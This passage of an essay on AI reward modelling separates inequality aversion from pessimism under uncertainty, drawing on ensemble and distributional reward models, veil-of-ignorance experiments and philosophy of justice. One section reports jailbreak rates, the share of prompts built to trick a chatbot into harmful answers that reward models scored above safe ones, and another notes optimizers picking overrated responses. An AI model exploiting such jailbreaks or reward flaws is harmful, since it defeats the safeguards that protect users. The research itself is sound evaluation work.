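The first part is 16 and the second is zero for the answer worth 9 and 1 with certainty. For the scholarship answer, the first is zero and the second is 16. This split is a useful first step, but it doesn't show whether people's rewards rise and fall together. An answer that gives one person 9 whenever the other gets 1 has the same split as the scholarship answer, even though it always leaves one of them worse off and the scholarship answer can't produce any inequality.

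The missing quantity is the covariance of errors between people. Let s² be the average variance of a person's reward across hypotheses, and let c be the average covariance between two different people's rewards. With n people,

- the expected variance between people under the true hypothesis is (variance between their average rewards) + (1 − 1/n)(s² − c)
- the variance of the population's average reward is s²/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

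These add up to the total. The last row of the table has four equally likely hypotheses, one for each combination of 9 and 1.

| Two people's rewards | Between people | Within people (s²) | Covariance (c) | Expected inequality | Uncertainty about the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1, known | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Both 9 or both 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Opposite fates | 0 | 16 | −16 | 16 | 0 |
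| Independent | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

When errors are independent across many people, nearly all of the within-person variance becomes expected inequality, because the errors cancel in the average but not for each individual, whereas none of it does when everyone shares the same error. A separate margin of error for each group therefore isn't enough to estimate expected inequality. Developers need each ensemble member to score a response for every group, so they can check whether the groups' scores are correlated across members.

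The design of the ensemble affects the answer. If each group has a separate reward model trained only on that group's comparisons, the estimated covariance between the groups' scores will be close to zero unless the models share pretraining. If the groups share features, an error in those features shifts all their scores at once. The covariance is informative only if it reflects the uncertainty that remains given the evidence, rather than which weights the models share.

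### When the spread disappears but the error remains

All of these measurements rely on the hypotheses in the table, and the members of an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant is worth 9 to high-income students and 1 to low-income students, but more labels of the same kind move every member's scores toward 9 and 4. The within-person variance then goes to zero, while the measured variance between people is 6.25 instead of 16.

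A tester who adds labels would see a pessimistic system's deduction vanish and would correctly classify the system as pessimistic. But the system would no longer be cautious, even though the 3-point error remains. An inequality-averse system would deduct too little. To find the error, developers need another kind of evidence, such as whether the students who got this answer could later pay for college.

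One proposed safeguard is to treat disagreement between annotators as a second warning sign. Singha divides an action's estimated value μ by

1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h),

where σ_m is the standard deviation of value estimates in an ensemble, σ_h is the standard deviation of annotators' ratings, and λ sets the strength of the discount. Both α and β are 0.5. Singha tested the rule in a small grid world containing a trap, a state with a high observed reward but a bad true one. The standard agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting for ensemble disagreement alone reduced this to 4 visits, discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about 0. Singha's explanation is that the ensemble sometimes converges on the wrong value, while the annotators continue to disagree.

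This works because the annotators' disagreement is a symptom of error. Of the three simulated annotators, one rates states close to their true cost, another rates the trap as mildly attractive, and the last gives it erratic ratings. The rule doesn't distinguish such error from a conflict of interests. With λ = 1, a standard deviation of 4 lowers a mean of 5 to 1.67, whether the spread comes from the ensemble or from the annotators. The first two tests would give identical results, and only the test with more labels would separate the two terms.

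Penalizing spread across annotators also differs from inequality aversion in the usual sense. Suppose an answer is worth 4 to each of two people, and a change raises one person's reward to 9 without affecting the other. This is an improvement under any prioritarian rule. Under Singha's formula, the mean rises to 6.5, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.5, so the score drops from 4 to 2.89. A tester can therefore also check whether a system rejects a change that benefits one person and harms nobody. If it does, it is penalizing spread itself rather than giving priority to the worse off.

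### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Another divides the reward scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each. Training uses ordinary comparisons. If people preferred response a to response b, the normal version adjusts its predictions to increase

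Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a random draw for a exceeds one for b.

The spread is supposed to represent hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but the reward model doesn't see, such as the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that it does not represent uncertainty from limited data and need not vanish with unlimited data.

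One study tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model was not told which was which. The study measured the share of the variation in reward that the visible text explained. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels only, 0.77 with harmlessness labels only and 0.53 with both. The lower share with both showed that something was missing from the combined data.

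They then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a method they call risk-averse optimization. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

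| Reward model trained on the combined data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced version, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring a response by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution isn't pessimism about uncertain rewards, because the spread comes from conflicting labels. More labels would not remove that spread, so the deduction for it would level off above zero. If the hidden context were the annotator's identity, this scoring would come close to maximin, because it would judge a response by the people it serves worst.

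The hidden context in the experiment was the labeling instruction, so no person was worst off, and a low score on either objective was in effect enough to reject a response. The result is good evidence that a low quantile helps when one response has to satisfy several standards, but only indirect evidence that the method would protect a minority of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count careless judgment as hidden context, so a response that people judge carelessly would get a lower score for a reason unrelated to inequality.

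The model also may not be able to learn the right distribution, since comparisons show how many people prefer an answer but not how much the others lose. In the normal version, the bottom 1% point is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so improving one person's reward can lower it. If two people both have a reward of 4, raising one to 9 lowers this score from 4 to about 0.7. The evenly spaced version doesn't have this problem, because improving someone's reward can't lower a true quantile.

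### Fixing the scale of the spread

Comparisons also can't determine the scale of the normal version's predictions, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it passes a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

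The models were trained on four datasets with split votes, ranging from 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. On a standard benchmark, the best anchored model trained on MultiPref was 82.1% accurate, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model and 73.2% for a model that predicted a normal distribution without anchors. For models trained on HelpSteer3, the figures were 83.8%, 79.4% and 78.7%. Predicting a variance therefore helped little without anchors to fix its scale.

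The anchor labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, not from a range of people, so the variance they determine may include errors in predicting the judge as well as human disagreement. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several responses by a low quantile of predicted reward, a separate gold model scored the chosen responses higher. This supports the pessimistic reading, because the gold model's single score per response can show that the penalty avoided overrated responses, but not who was badly off.

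*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a normal distribution. Its model turns random noise step by step into a possible reward, and repeating this gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have several peaks. Human ratings often have several peaks too. In HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs overall, though 87% of harmlessness judgments were unanimous.

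The model's samples had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by 2 or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The share rises with disagreement, as expected if the peaks reflect disagreement, but the samples also had several peaks for more than a third of the responses on which people nearly agreed, so much of the model's spread must come from something else.

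The model's spread also predicts mistakes. On problems with a correct answer, setting aside the 30% of cases where the choice was least certain raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and by 6.2 points in mathematics. Disagreement about values can't explain the gain in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong for everyone. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean also helped slightly, raising the score from 57.64 to 57.80 with 32 candidate responses. The same subtraction would lower the reward of a response that divides people, so this model doesn't separate inequality aversion from pessimism.

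### Do epistemic scores track human disagreement?

Even a measure designed to capture only the model's ignorance may vary with disagreement among people. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, examined this with photographs of faces, each labeled by ten people who chose among eight emotions. They trained five image models with different seeds. Their aleatoric score, meant to capture ambiguity in the image itself, is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. Their epistemic score is the additional uncertainty due to differences between the five models' predictions.

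The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement among annotators, compared with 0.586 for the epistemic score. The difference is statistically clear but small, so the epistemic score, which was meant to measure ignorance, was also a fairly good measure of human disagreement. Both scores rose when the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, and the epistemic score was only slightly better at detecting the corruption.

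Sorting images by the epistemic score still helped somewhat. With a threshold that rejected 70% of the corrupted images, it kept 18% of the clean but ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for ordinary model confidence. But it rejected the other 82%. If a reward system used a similar score for its pessimism, much of the penalty would fall on responses that divide people, so the system could appear inequality-averse in the test with known rewards when it isn't.

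The opposite mistake is also possible. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image models with human labels on two datasets. The share of images on which all eight models agreed but people disagreed was 33.5% for faces and 50.4% for everyday objects and animals. Individual models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement between the models did little better. The models were unanimous on 93% of the object and animal images that people agreed about and 78% of those that people disagreed about.

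Some of this gap comes from a strict definition of disagreement. About 50 people labeled each object image, and a single different answer counts as disagreement. On the 5,044 object images where the models agreed and people didn't, the models' shared label was wrong only 8 times, so many of the dissenting labels were probably slips. Disagreement about the faces is harder to dismiss. Agreement within an ensemble is still poor evidence that people agree, and even weaker evidence that a response serves them equally well.

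### Measuring each source separately

A more direct approach is to use a different source of information for each score. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classification with a method called CREDENCE. CREDENCE predicts simple features of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five predictors estimate each feature, and the variance of their estimates is the epistemic score. Another predictor, trained on records of annotator disagreement, gives the aleatoric score. The table shows correlations for the smallest language model in the paper, with a conventional ensemble for comparison.

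| Dataset | Epistemic score and errors: CREDENCE | Epistemic score and errors: ensemble | Aleatoric score and disagreement: CREDENCE | Aleatoric score and disagreement: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.742 | 0.345 |
| Emotions | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.183 | 0.112 |
| Hate speech | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.412 | 0.267 |

The improvement is mostly in predicting disagreement, which is unsurprising because CREDENCE trains on it directly. The epistemic score still predicts errors only weakly. The best result, for restaurant reviews, may not reflect disagreement, because it measures how often annotators marked a feature "unknown", and they can agree that a review doesn't mention the food.

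Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues recommend that developers collect more data when the epistemic score is high, send a case to a human when the aleatoric score is high, and have the system abstain when both are high. This fits with uncertainty and inequality needing different remedies. But a disagreement score is the same whether an answer serves two students in ten badly or eight in ten. To give priority to the worst off, a system also needs data on which students those are and how much they lose.

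## Do people's own choices separate inequality aversion from risk aversion?

An objective with one parameter for inequality aversion across people and another for pessimism across hypotheses needs a value for each, and developers might hope to get both from the public. Economists have often studied attitudes to inequality and risk by asking people to choose behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which position in a group they will have. These choices mix the two attitudes, because someone who picks an equal distribution may dislike inequality or may only want to avoid ending up with the small share.

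In one game, a player with 12 units transfers x of them to another player, but half of every transfer disappears, so the two end up with 12 − x and x/2. Suppose one of the players chooses x = 4 before a coin toss assigns the roles, which leaves payoffs of 8 and 2. A selfish person whose utility is the square root of their own payoff would do this, because √(12 − x) + √(x/2) is largest when x is 4. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of the two players' payoffs would also choose 4, even with no coin toss. To separate risk aversion from inequality aversion, an experimenter has to remove either the risk or the second person.

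### Removing the second person

*Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch 2008; journal version Schildberg-Hörisch 2010) reports an experiment using three versions of this game with 167 students in Mannheim, paying one euro per unit. In the dictator version, students know they hold the 12 units. In the veil version, they choose before learning their role. In the solo version, they face the same coin toss alone, and nobody receives the other role's share. The veil and solo versions carry the same risk, so any difference in students' choices between them should come from the presence of a second person.

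| Version | Own payoff at risk | Second person | Average transfer, men | Average transfer, women | Average transfer, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | No | Yes | 0.76 | 2.37 | 1.61 |
| Solo | Yes | No | 2.72 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| Veil | Yes | Yes | 2.81 | 5.00 | 3.48 |

Students transferred almost as much alone as behind the veil, so most of the average transfer looks like insurance. Adding a second person barely changed men's average transfer but raised women's by 1.31 units. Among students who played both versions, the change was statistically significant for the 40 women but not for the 91 men.

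The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. Behind the veil, 35% of students transferred more than in their solo choice, 21% transferred less and 44% transferred the same amount. Those who transferred less may have cared about the players' combined total, since half of each transfer is lost. So a small difference in averages doesn't show that people ignored the other player.

Transferring 8 units gives both players 4, which is the maximin choice. Only 18 of 131 students chose it behind the veil, and only 3 of those 18 also transferred 8 when alone. Hörisch takes this as evidence against the utilitarian claim that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin, because some people choose it out of concern for equality.

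In this game, a selfish person needs a relative risk aversion of only about 4, not infinite, to choose 8, because students could transfer only whole units. Relative risk aversion is economists' usual measure and equals 1 − α in the power means, so it is 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm.

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, compared the same three situations with 192 students in Alicante. In each of 24 rounds, a student chose among four pairs of prizes. For the veil and solo versions, the researchers modelled the value of a pair as

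average prize − γ · standard deviation,

where a larger γ means more aversion to spread. They estimated γ at 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 for solo lotteries. Prizes of 9 and 1 would then be worth 3.61 and 3.74 respectively, so someone with either value of γ would prefer a sure 4.

The two estimates are not significantly different, and Frignani and Ponti reasonably conclude that risk aversion alone could explain choices behind the veil. But their standard errors are also consistent with γ being up to about 0.07 higher behind the veil, which is a fifth of its total value. Concerns for equality and for the total payoff could also offset each other, as they partly did among Hörisch's students.

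When students knew their position, the estimate fell to 0.267. This version had no risk, but reducing inequality could cost students money, so the estimate depends on their generosity as well as how they judge inequality.

### Removing the risk to oneself

*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants chose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a power mean with α between −1 and −2. Most participants were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society. Risk aversion can't explain this willingness if their own income is certain, though they might expect a more equal society to benefit them in other ways, such as by reducing crime.

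In Hörisch's solo game, a selfish person with a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3 who cared only about the payoff from the game would transfer 7 units. The students transferred about 3 on average, and nearly a third transferred nothing. People may be much less cautious about 12 euros than about an income they have to live on, so an estimate from one setting can't simply be used in the other.

Another approach is to ask people to decide for others, with nothing at stake for themselves. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (2023), university students acted as impartial spectators. They disliked both risks to other people's health and giving people unequal expected health. But the students who were more averse to risk weren't systematically more averse to this inequality, though we would expect them to be if a single attitude produced both. Carlsson and colleagues,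 however, found that women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality than other participants.

### Unequal outcomes or a shared risk

Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, put both attitudes to the general public. In July 2012, interviewers visited 422 adults at home in and around Madrid and Barcelona, and 414 gave usable answers. Respondents imagined a community of 1,000 people facing a loss over the next year. Under the baseline policy, everyone would lose two weeks. The alternative depended on the question:

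- **Unequal outcomes.** Half the people, chosen at random, would each lose more than two weeks, and the others would lose nothing.
- **Social risk.** There was a 50% chance that everyone would suffer the larger loss and a 50% chance that nobody would lose anything.

Each question appeared once with weeks of serious illness and once with weeks of lost income. The larger loss started at three weeks and rose one week at a time, up to six, until the respondent preferred the baseline. At four weeks, the average loss is the same under both policies, so someone indifferent to spread would accept the alternative at three weeks and reject it at five.

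At three weeks, the alternative has an average loss of only 1.5 weeks. Still, 38.9% of respondents rejected it when it meant unequal income losses, and 28.7% when it meant a shared risk to income. For illness, 20.5% rejected it when it meant unequal outcomes, and 24.4% when it meant a shared risk.

The order was the same when the researchers fitted welfare functions to all the answers. They used both a power-mean form, with constant relative aversion, and an exponential form, with constant absolute aversion. The table shows the estimated differences between the aversion parameters.

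| Comparison | Relative aversion | Absolute aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Health: social risk minus inequality | 4.0 | 0.080 |
| Income: social risk minus inequality | −2.9 | −0.058 |
| Inequality: income minus health | 10.0 | 0.242 |
| Social risk: income minus health | 2.9 | 0.017 (not significant) |

People were therefore more averse to social risk than to inequality in health, but more averse to inequality than to social risk in income. This is good evidence that respondents weren't applying one attitude to every question. In both kinds of question, each member of the community has a 50% chance of the larger loss. Someone who considered only each person's chances of loss would answer both the same way, so the difference must come from whether people's losses occur together.

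The levels of the parameters are much less informative. Someone who is indifferent between the baseline and a three-week loss for half the people values 50 good weeks for everyone the same as 49 for half and 52 for the rest. This implies a relative aversion of about 24, or a β of about 2.1 weeks in the exponential formula. Respondents who accepted a three-week loss but rejected a four-week one could have any aversion between 0 and 24, so the survey can't distinguish 2 from 20. Abásolo and Tsuchiya stress the differences between the parameters rather than their levels.

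Abásolo and Tsuchiya also suggest that the economic crisis in Spain may have made people more sensitive to income inequality. People who answered the health questions first were also more averse to income inequality. The result for health conflicts with two earlier studies that they discuss. Keller and Sarin's students, considering trapped miners, and Kroll and Davidovitz's eight-year-olds, dividing candy bars, preferred a shared risk to unequal outcomes. Those studies compared the two options directly, which may have made the inequality more noticeable.

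Researchers in the Netherlands have split these attitudes into attitudes toward two kinds of risk and two kinds of inequality. Individual risk is the uncertainty each person faces, and collective risk is uncertainty about how the whole group will do. Ex ante inequality is inequality in people's prospects, and ex post inequality is inequality in their final outcomes. Two of the studies have conflicting findings about which of the four are disliked.

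| | Individual risk | Collective risk | Ex ante inequality | Ex post inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks* | Averse | Seeking | Averse | Seeking |
| Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth* | Neutral | Averse | Averse | Averse |

Only the aversion to ex ante inequality appears in both studies. Attema and colleagues used a large representative sample, while Rohde and Rohde ran a laboratory experiment. Rohde and Rohde suggest that their subjects may have been trying to avoid responsibility for what happened to others.

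*On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth* (Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen, 2026) later repeated the representative design with a Dutch panel. The main patterns, including widespread inequality aversion, held for the population as a whole, but the correlation between a person's answers on the two occasions was only modest. When the researchers sorted people by how they chose, the largest group was utilitarian, followed by those who compared final outcomes and then those who compared prospects. An average parameter could therefore be wrong for most people even if it described the population reasonably well.

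### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the veil to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. Some members had fields with many trees, and others had poor fields. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with good fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they also describe it as maximizing the lowest outcome, which is maximin.

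Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing it. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half the informed participants had chosen it, about 72% of those behind the veil would have done so. The effect was also significant in three of the other four studies.

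This comparison doesn't isolate inequality aversion, because the veil hides participants' interests and exposes them to risk at the same time. A selfish person with a good field would choose to maximize the harvest, but behind the veil the same person might protect themselves against getting a poor field.

Weidinger and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk with a questionnaire and asked them to explain their choice. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard measure of fit, while mentions of fairness, equality or equitability in the explanations accounted for 51.2%. The researchers conclude that fairness influences these choices more than risk does.

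The two percentages aren't really comparable. Participants explained their choices afterward, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness. The risk questionnaire was separate and may predict any one decision poorly. An explanation can also include both fairness and risk. One participant, who didn't know which field was coming, decided that "I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

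Variations on the experiment give better evidence, but they support different explanations. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other group members were bots, which makes the choice much like Hörisch's solo game. The veil still raised the odds of the prioritarian choice by a factor of 4.5, although no other person could gain. This suggests that caution about one's own bonus played a part, or that people apply fairness out of habit. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the charts of the outcomes. The veil's effect was no longer significant. Participants who only wanted to insure themselves could have seen the same risk in the charts, so the wording seems to matter too.

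The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen the prioritarian principle moved to a good field, which gave them a reason to switch. Among them, 66% of the veil group kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Nobody in this round was uncertain about their own field, so insurance can't explain the difference. But the round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle. When the other players were bots, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

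### Separate parameters in health care

If people's attitudes to risk and inequality differ, using one concave function for both can lead to the wrong policy. *Priority Setting in Health Care* (Echazu and Nocetti, 2013) gives the two attitudes separate parameters. Its formula is the ex ante version of the two-parameter objective, so it calculates each person's certainty equivalent before comparing people.

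An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Ann's health will be 4 for certain. Bob's will be 1 or 9, with equal probability. A treatment can raise either patient's health by 1. The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of each choice.

| Attitudes | Treat Ann | Treat Bob | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root for both risk and inequality | 4.49 | 4.60 | Bob |
| Square root for inequality, no risk aversion | 5.00 | 4.95 | Ann |
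| Square root for risk, no inequality aversion | 4.50 | 4.62 | Bob |

The first two rows have the same inequality aversion but favor different patients. Without risk aversion, Bob's prospects are worth 5 and Ann's health is worth 4, so Ann is worse off. With risk aversion, Bob's prospects are worth 4 too, and treating him does more good because it also protects him against the bad outcome. The usual expected-utility approach sums one concave function of health over both patients, so it can represent the first row but not the second.

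Echazu and Nocetti examine how uncertainty about the severity of an illness and the effectiveness of a treatment changes the best allocation of health-care resources. They find that the effect can differ sharply from the effect under standard expected utility.

### Using measured attitudes in a training objective

These studies show that researchers can measure the two attitudes separately, at least for groups. Turning the measurements into settings for an AI system is harder. Abásolo and Tsuchiya warn against automatically using a parameter measured for income in decisions about health, and a reward score differs more from income and health than they differ from each other. A relative aversion of 2 has a clear meaning for income, where zero means no money, but Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero.

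Showing that people hold an attitude also doesn't justify it. Nearly half of the Spanish respondents preferred unequal illness to equal illness even when the average loss was at least as large, but their preference doesn't make such a policy fair. Developers would have to decide whose attitudes to use, since men and women differed in Hörisch's study and many people in the Dutch panel changed their answers. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence like theirs can inform the choice of principles for AI but can't settle it.

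The evidence is an even weaker guide to pessimism. Hörisch's coin toss and the Spanish survey's social risk both have a known probability of 50%, so they measure attitudes to risk. Developers who train on a learned reward face ambiguity instead, because they don't know the probability that the reward is wrong.

How pessimistic a system should be also depends on how much its reward model overrates the responses an optimizer selects. Developers can estimate this by collecting new labels on those responses, but surveys of the public can't reveal it.

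## Does caution under uncertainty support priority for the worst off?

Philosophers also use the veil of ignorance to argue about justice. They reason that if a reasonable person would choose cautiously behind the veil, then a just society gives extra weight to whoever ends up badly off. Inequality aversion would then follow from caution, and justifying caution would largely justify inequality aversion too.

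### From cautious choices to principles of justice

According to Stefánsson's *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2019), every version of the argument assumes that preferences behind the veil show which distributions are better, and that people there can compare everyone's well-being on one scale. The versions differ over what people know about their chances of ending up in each position and how cautious they should be.

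Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it. He assumed that they had an equal chance of being each person and would maximize expected utility. Averaging over equally likely positions is the same as averaging over people, so these two assumptions lead to average utilitarianism.

Rawls gave the people behind the veil of ignorance no basis for assigning probabilities. This doesn't lead to maximin by itself, since someone without probabilities could still give some weight to the better outcomes. His argument for maximin also depends heavily on the assumptions that these people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and that the alternatives might turn out to be intolerable.

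The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption that the probabilities are known but adds a premise about choosing for others. If we must choose between two medical treatments for a stranger whose attitude to risk we don't know, Buchak thinks we should choose the less risky one, within reason. She thinks people behind the veil should likewise adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her decision theory, this means giving more weight to lower-ranked outcomes, and therefore to people who are worse off than others.

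For two groups of equal size, Buchak's rule in the table gives the worse-off group a weight of ¾ and the better-off group ¼. The Gini-based rule gives the same weights to two people.

| Well-being of the two groups | Harsanyi | Buchak | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Harsanyi's rule ranks both unequal distributions above giving everyone 4, and Rawls's ranks both below it. Buchak's rule ranks only the distribution of 9 and 3 above it, because the rule gives priority to the worse off but still counts gains to the better off.

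Buchak also holds that if we know someone's attitude to risk, we should defer to it. This makes the case for priority depend partly on our not knowing people's attitudes to risk. If we learned from a survey that an assistant's users were quite relaxed about risk, the premise would no longer seem to require much priority for the worst off, even though they would be just as badly off as before.

### What ambiguity aversion adds

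Stefánsson takes a position between Rawls and Harsanyi, in which people behind the veil of ignorance have beliefs about their chances but aren't sure of them. He argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion, because it is a dislike of spread in the possible chances. Many reasonable people have this attitude, so Buchak's premise implies that people behind the veil should have it too.

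He illustrates the attitude with two coins, each of which pays $10 if it lands heads. We know one coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Our best estimate of the chance of winning is 50% for both coins, but an ambiguity-averse person prefers the fair one.

This preference violates Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we know how things turned out, it doesn't matter what the chances were. If the principle is right, a win is worth the same with either coin, and so is a loss, which means the two bets must be equally good. Someone who prefers the fair coin must think that losing is less bad, or winning is better, after a fair chance. Diamond's argument about fair chances relies on a similar idea.

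Behind the veil, the chance of ending up in a position equals the share of people who hold it. If chances matter in themselves, the value of a person's position depends on how many other people share it. Stefánsson calls the resulting theory Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism and classifies it as egalitarian, because what one person's well-being adds to the total depends partly on how well off others are.

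This can't be standard utilitarianism or prioritarianism, because both treat each person's contribution as independent of everyone else's. Suppose half the people in one society have 9 and half have 1, while in another there is an even chance that everyone has 9 or everyone has 1. The unequal society corresponds to the fair coin and the gamble to the coin with unknown odds, so an ambiguity-averse person prefers the unequal society. Average utilitarianism values both at 5, and a prioritarian who uses square roots values both at 2, so neither theory supports that preference.

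But that preference is for the unequal society. If the two equal societies are worth 9 and 1, the toss-up is worth 5, so the unequal society must be worth more than 5 to an ambiguity-averse person. On the same scale, inequality aversion would make it worth less than 5. Stefánsson's proof shows that the distribution has to matter, but to conclude that more equal distributions are better, he also relies on general risk aversion behind the veil. In this example, ambiguity aversion favors the unequal society.

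Stefánsson grants that utilitarians and prioritarians could take his result as a reason to reject one of the premises. He also suggests that an argument so sensitive to subtle modeling choices may be unable to settle the debate. The table of Harsanyi's, Buchak's and Rawls's rules supports this suggestion, because each author reaches a different principle by making different assumptions about what people behind the veil know or how they respond to it.

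Bradley (2022) raises a further difficulty for cautious views in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*. He proves that an impartial observer must be neutral towards uncertainty if the observer doesn't care which person gets which outcome, regards an option as at least as good overall whenever it is at least as good in every state, and responds, in a weak sense, to how good each person's prospects are.

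The tension arises in the case of opposite fates, where one of Ann and Bob gets 1 and the other gets 0, but we don't know who gets which. Whoever gets the 1, the outcome is the same, apart from the names, as when Ann is certain to get it, so the impartial observer must find the two options equally good. But an observer who deducts something for each person's uncertain prospects would rank opposite fates lower. According to Bradley, we must either give up such caution or reject one of the conditions.

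### One life or several

The main objection to deriving justice from choices behind the veil is that people are separate. Someone who risks getting 1 for a chance of 9 and loses had a chance of winning. In a society where some people have 9 and others have 1, some people get the gains and others bear the losses. The objection challenges the premise that preferences behind the veil show which distributions are better.

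Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) make a related argument against prioritarianism in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. They hold that weighing possible outcomes within one life differs morally from weighing one person's loss against another's gain, and that prioritarianism does not account for this difference. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* discusses their argument and cites Rawls, Nagel and Robert Nozick as earlier sources on the subject.

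Suppose a patient has an equal chance of developing a mild condition, which would leave her well-being at 8, or a severe one, which would leave it at 3. She must take one of two drugs before she knows which condition she will have. One drug raises the 8 to 9, and the other raises the 3 to 4. Her expected well-being is 6 with either drug, so if the numbers already reflect how much each outcome matters to her, including her considered attitude to risk, there is no reason to prefer one. But if one patient is certain to have the mild condition and another the severe one, and a doctor can provide only one of the drugs, there is a good reason to help the patient at 3.

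The table compares two of the rules for combining people and hypotheses, with square roots throughout.

| | One patient: drug for mild condition | One patient: drug for severe condition | Two patients: help the one at 8 | Two patients: help the one at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root on every cell | 5.60 | 5.83 | 5.60 | 5.83 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 6 | 6 | 5.60 | 5.83 |

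Taking the square root of every cell gives priority to the worse outcome in both cases, as if the patient's two possible futures were two people. This is the common form of prioritarianism that Otsuka and Voorhoeve criticize. Fleurbaey's criterion, the expected equally distributed equivalent, treats the two cases differently, because with only one person there is nothing to equalize.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. It does not let a large gain for one person cancel an equal loss for someone worse off, as we would expect of a view that takes separateness seriously. Porter concedes that prioritarianism may fail to account for the unity of each individual's life. But he doesn't think this counts straightforwardly against it as a view about distributive justice, and he argues that the objection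 ultimately rests on an intuition that isn't decisive.

This seems a fair defense of giving priority to worse-off people. It gives weaker support to a developer who applies one concave function to every combination of user and reward model, because many of those combinations describe possible outcomes for the same user. Ignoring the unity of a life is a more serious fault when most of the variation in reward comes from uncertainty rather than from differences between users.

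### Reasons for pessimism about rewards

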